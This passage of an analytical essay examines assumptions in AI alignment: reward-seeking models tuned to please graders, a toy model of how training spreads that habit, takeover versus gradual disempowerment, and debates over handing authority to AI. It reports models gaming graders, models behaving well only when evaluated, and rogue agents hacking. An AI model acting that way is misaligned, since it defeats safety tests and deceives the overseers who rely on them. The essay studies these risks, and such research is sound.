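The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. The researchers also tested an open OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on its tasks. This training more than doubled the model's average shift towards the grader, from 33 to 86 points.

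These versions of o3 had no safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released model would behave. The upward trend also varied in strength across 14 further coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model with different training, so it does not refute the o3 results, but it is a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models reward-seeking.

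Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on pleasing the grader as reinforcement learning increases, because that strategy scores well in many kinds of tasks.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen without anyone choosing a goal. Suppose a model starts 10 per cent of its attempts by working out what the grader will check. These attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, and each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success. After one round, the share that begins this way is

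(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 13%,

and after ten rounds it is 66 per cent. If the ten rounds use ten different kinds of task, working out what the grader checks still helps in all of them and still reaches 66 per cent. A trick that helps just as much, but with only one kind of task, stops at 13 per cent. This is awkward for developers, because adding variety is a standard way to get rid of bad habits.

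The early writers were right to separate goals from ability. The two versions of o3 differed in what they responded to, and a test of programming skill alone would not have revealed this. In one respect, a reward-seeking model resembles the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 design, which treats its programmers' statements as evidence about what its goals should be. Both change their behaviour when they learn more about what someone wants, but the reward-seeking model tries to satisfy the grader instead of the people the grader is supposed to represent.

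The early assumption that designers specify an AI's goals is wrong for today's models. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something that can appear in some situations and not in others, so a model may not have a single goal that anyone could write down or identify. Work on choosing the right principles is useful only to the extent that training can instil them, and researchers know much less about instilling principles than about choosing them.

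### One decisive attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop research on superintelligence largely because they think the first AI strong enough to kill everyone will also be the first real test. Reward-seeking strengthens their case, because a model can behave well only while it expects to be graded, even if it isn't planning a takeover as Bostrom's machine was. Højmark and colleagues warn that good results on safety tests might then fail to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

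AI has already caused serious harm without ending people's ability to respond. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions hacking by hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents in July and a hacker who used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites in October 2026. These agents were too weak to kill everyone, but people can study such failures to find faults that stronger systems would share, and change how they build and monitor agents.

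*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) also challenges this assumption, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their future through many small changes, even if no AI ever makes a decisive attempt to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

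The losses can reinforce one another. People who lose their economic importance have less money and bargaining power with which to influence governments, and governments that no longer depend on their taxes have less reason to protect their incomes. Voters could in principle reverse the process, but this gets harder as their influence shrinks. Suppose people lose 3 per cent of their remaining influence each year. The amount left after 23 years is

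0.97^23 ≈ 50%.

No single year in this example looks like a takeover, so people cannot use the rule "get it right the first time" to decide when to act.

Those who expect a sudden takeover can reply that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would act long before people had gradually lost their influence. They can also point out that if AI systems really did what people wanted, people could ask them to watch for a loss of influence and help prevent it. This second point is a strong objection to the claim that people would be disempowered even if AI were well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company or country that keeps people in charge at a high cost may lose to a competitor that does not. An AI that faithfully serves one company would help that company compete, even if everyone would be better off with a general agreement to slow down.

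Neither side has much direct evidence, since nobody has seen a sudden takeover or a complete gradual one. The two dangers can also combine, because a sudden takeover would be easier if people had already given AI control of factories, weapons and computer networks.

The assumption is still right for any system that people could not correct after a mistake. It becomes a bias when researchers use it to dismiss evidence from weaker systems or ignore damage that builds up slowly. A reasonable rule is to demand the most certainty before irreversible steps, such as letting an AI control its own shutdown, and rely more on trial and error elsewhere.

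### Technical work before institutions

In 2004 the Singularity Institute wanted to finish a theory of an AI's goals before anyone built the AI, and Yudkowsky doubted that regulation could help. Altman's 2025 essay proposes a similar order, with developers solving alignment before they spread superintelligence widely. A sensible argument for this order is that a government cannot require companies to pass a safety test that nobody has invented, and that a superintelligence with bad goals might defeat any institution that tried to restrain it.

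Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the order. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and set the pace of its effects. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning the best companies' models would not be enough. They want many kinds of defence, including alignment. The most neglected, they say, is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever caused it.

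Kapoor and colleagues divide opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects. In their account, many company leaders see the potential but ignore the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI itself. Others see the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that society gets the benefits and can cope with the risks.

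Their example is medicine. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait eight years, so work on faster and safer trials would matter more than further progress in AI. The argument is convincing for benefits but less so for harms, because an attacker does not have to wait for a clinical trial or a regulator's approval.

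Defences against attack can improve without a solution to alignment. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described how AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026, and how people disclosed them in an urgent effort to improve security. Repairing such a flaw protects against criminals, hostile governments and misaligned AI. An AI that could find new flaws faster than people can repair them would weaken this defence, but the repairs would still make an attack harder.

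Many people who build AI now also want outside institutions to act. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and now leads Anthropic, all called for regulation of the most advanced AI within five weeks. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). By September, AI leaders increasingly thought they could not safely slow the race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Company leaders may prefer rules that also restrain their competitors, but the problem is still real, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a lead.

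It is harder to tell whether the old order still determines who works on what. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. If these estimates are roughly right, safety organisations neglect institutions less than the early plans might suggest. But the count covers people who see themselves as working on AI safety. It would leave out most people who repair software, run hospitals or write labour law, so it doesn't measure the total effort that goes into resilience.

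Technical and institutional work are also harder to separate than the old technical-first order implies. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable technical remedy was to decide which agent was responsible and write down the rules. Waiting for a complete solution to alignment before working on institutions is therefore a bias. Institutions take years to change, so starting later would leave them unprepared even if the technical work succeeded. Putting institutions first would be just as mistaken, since regulators still need informative tests.

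### People as unchanged overseers

Vinge and Moravec expected people to change themselves to keep up with machines. Most alignment research instead assumes that ordinary people will supervise AI, approve its plans and correct its mistakes. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public over whether people should keep that role.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Amodei, who said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to people. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse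 decisions.

Rival leaders objected, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Ball had already complained of a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over from people as the driving force in society. He claimed that most people in the industry think this is inevitable, but not that they want it.

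Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that developers might need to slow or stop some uses, including letting AI build its successors without enough human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control while building much the same products, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

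Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly fit his distinction because they concern particular kinds of decision. An exception is his suggestion in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. Distributing resources is a large part of government, even if the AI bases its decisions on human values.

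We know little about how common such views are. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Ball works for one of Anthropic's competitors. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity and preferred this to everyone dying. Teslo found such thinking common in San Francisco, but had lived there for only three weeks.

The case for handing over individual decisions gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80 per cent of an AI's mistakes but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, review lowers the error rate to

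0.2 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 6.5%.

If the AI is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the same review raises the error rate to

0.2 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% ≈ 5.2%.

In a hospital, insisting on review in the second case would lead to deaths. But an average error rate leaves out much of the reason for oversight. A model that makes few ordinary mistakes might still act against people in a rare situation with very high stakes. People may also want to decide how they live even when a machine would choose better, which is Amodei's own argument against letting AI govern.

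His distinction between tasks and government is useful, but it may not hold as AI takes on more tasks. If AI writes the budget, drafts the laws and advises every official, elected politicians could keep their formal powers while understanding very little of what they approve. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly worries that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. This is the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it could happen without anyone voting for it.

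Researchers can reasonably assume for now that overseers will be unmodified humans. Mills notes that Musk still supports technology to amplify the human brain, but safety plans cannot rely on an enhancement that nobody has built. Assuming that these overseers will remain effective goes further than the evidence supports. Their effectiveness depends on whether they have enough time, understanding and legal authority to refuse what an AI proposes. Researchers can measure some of this now, for example by planting errors in an AI's work and counting how many reviewers find.
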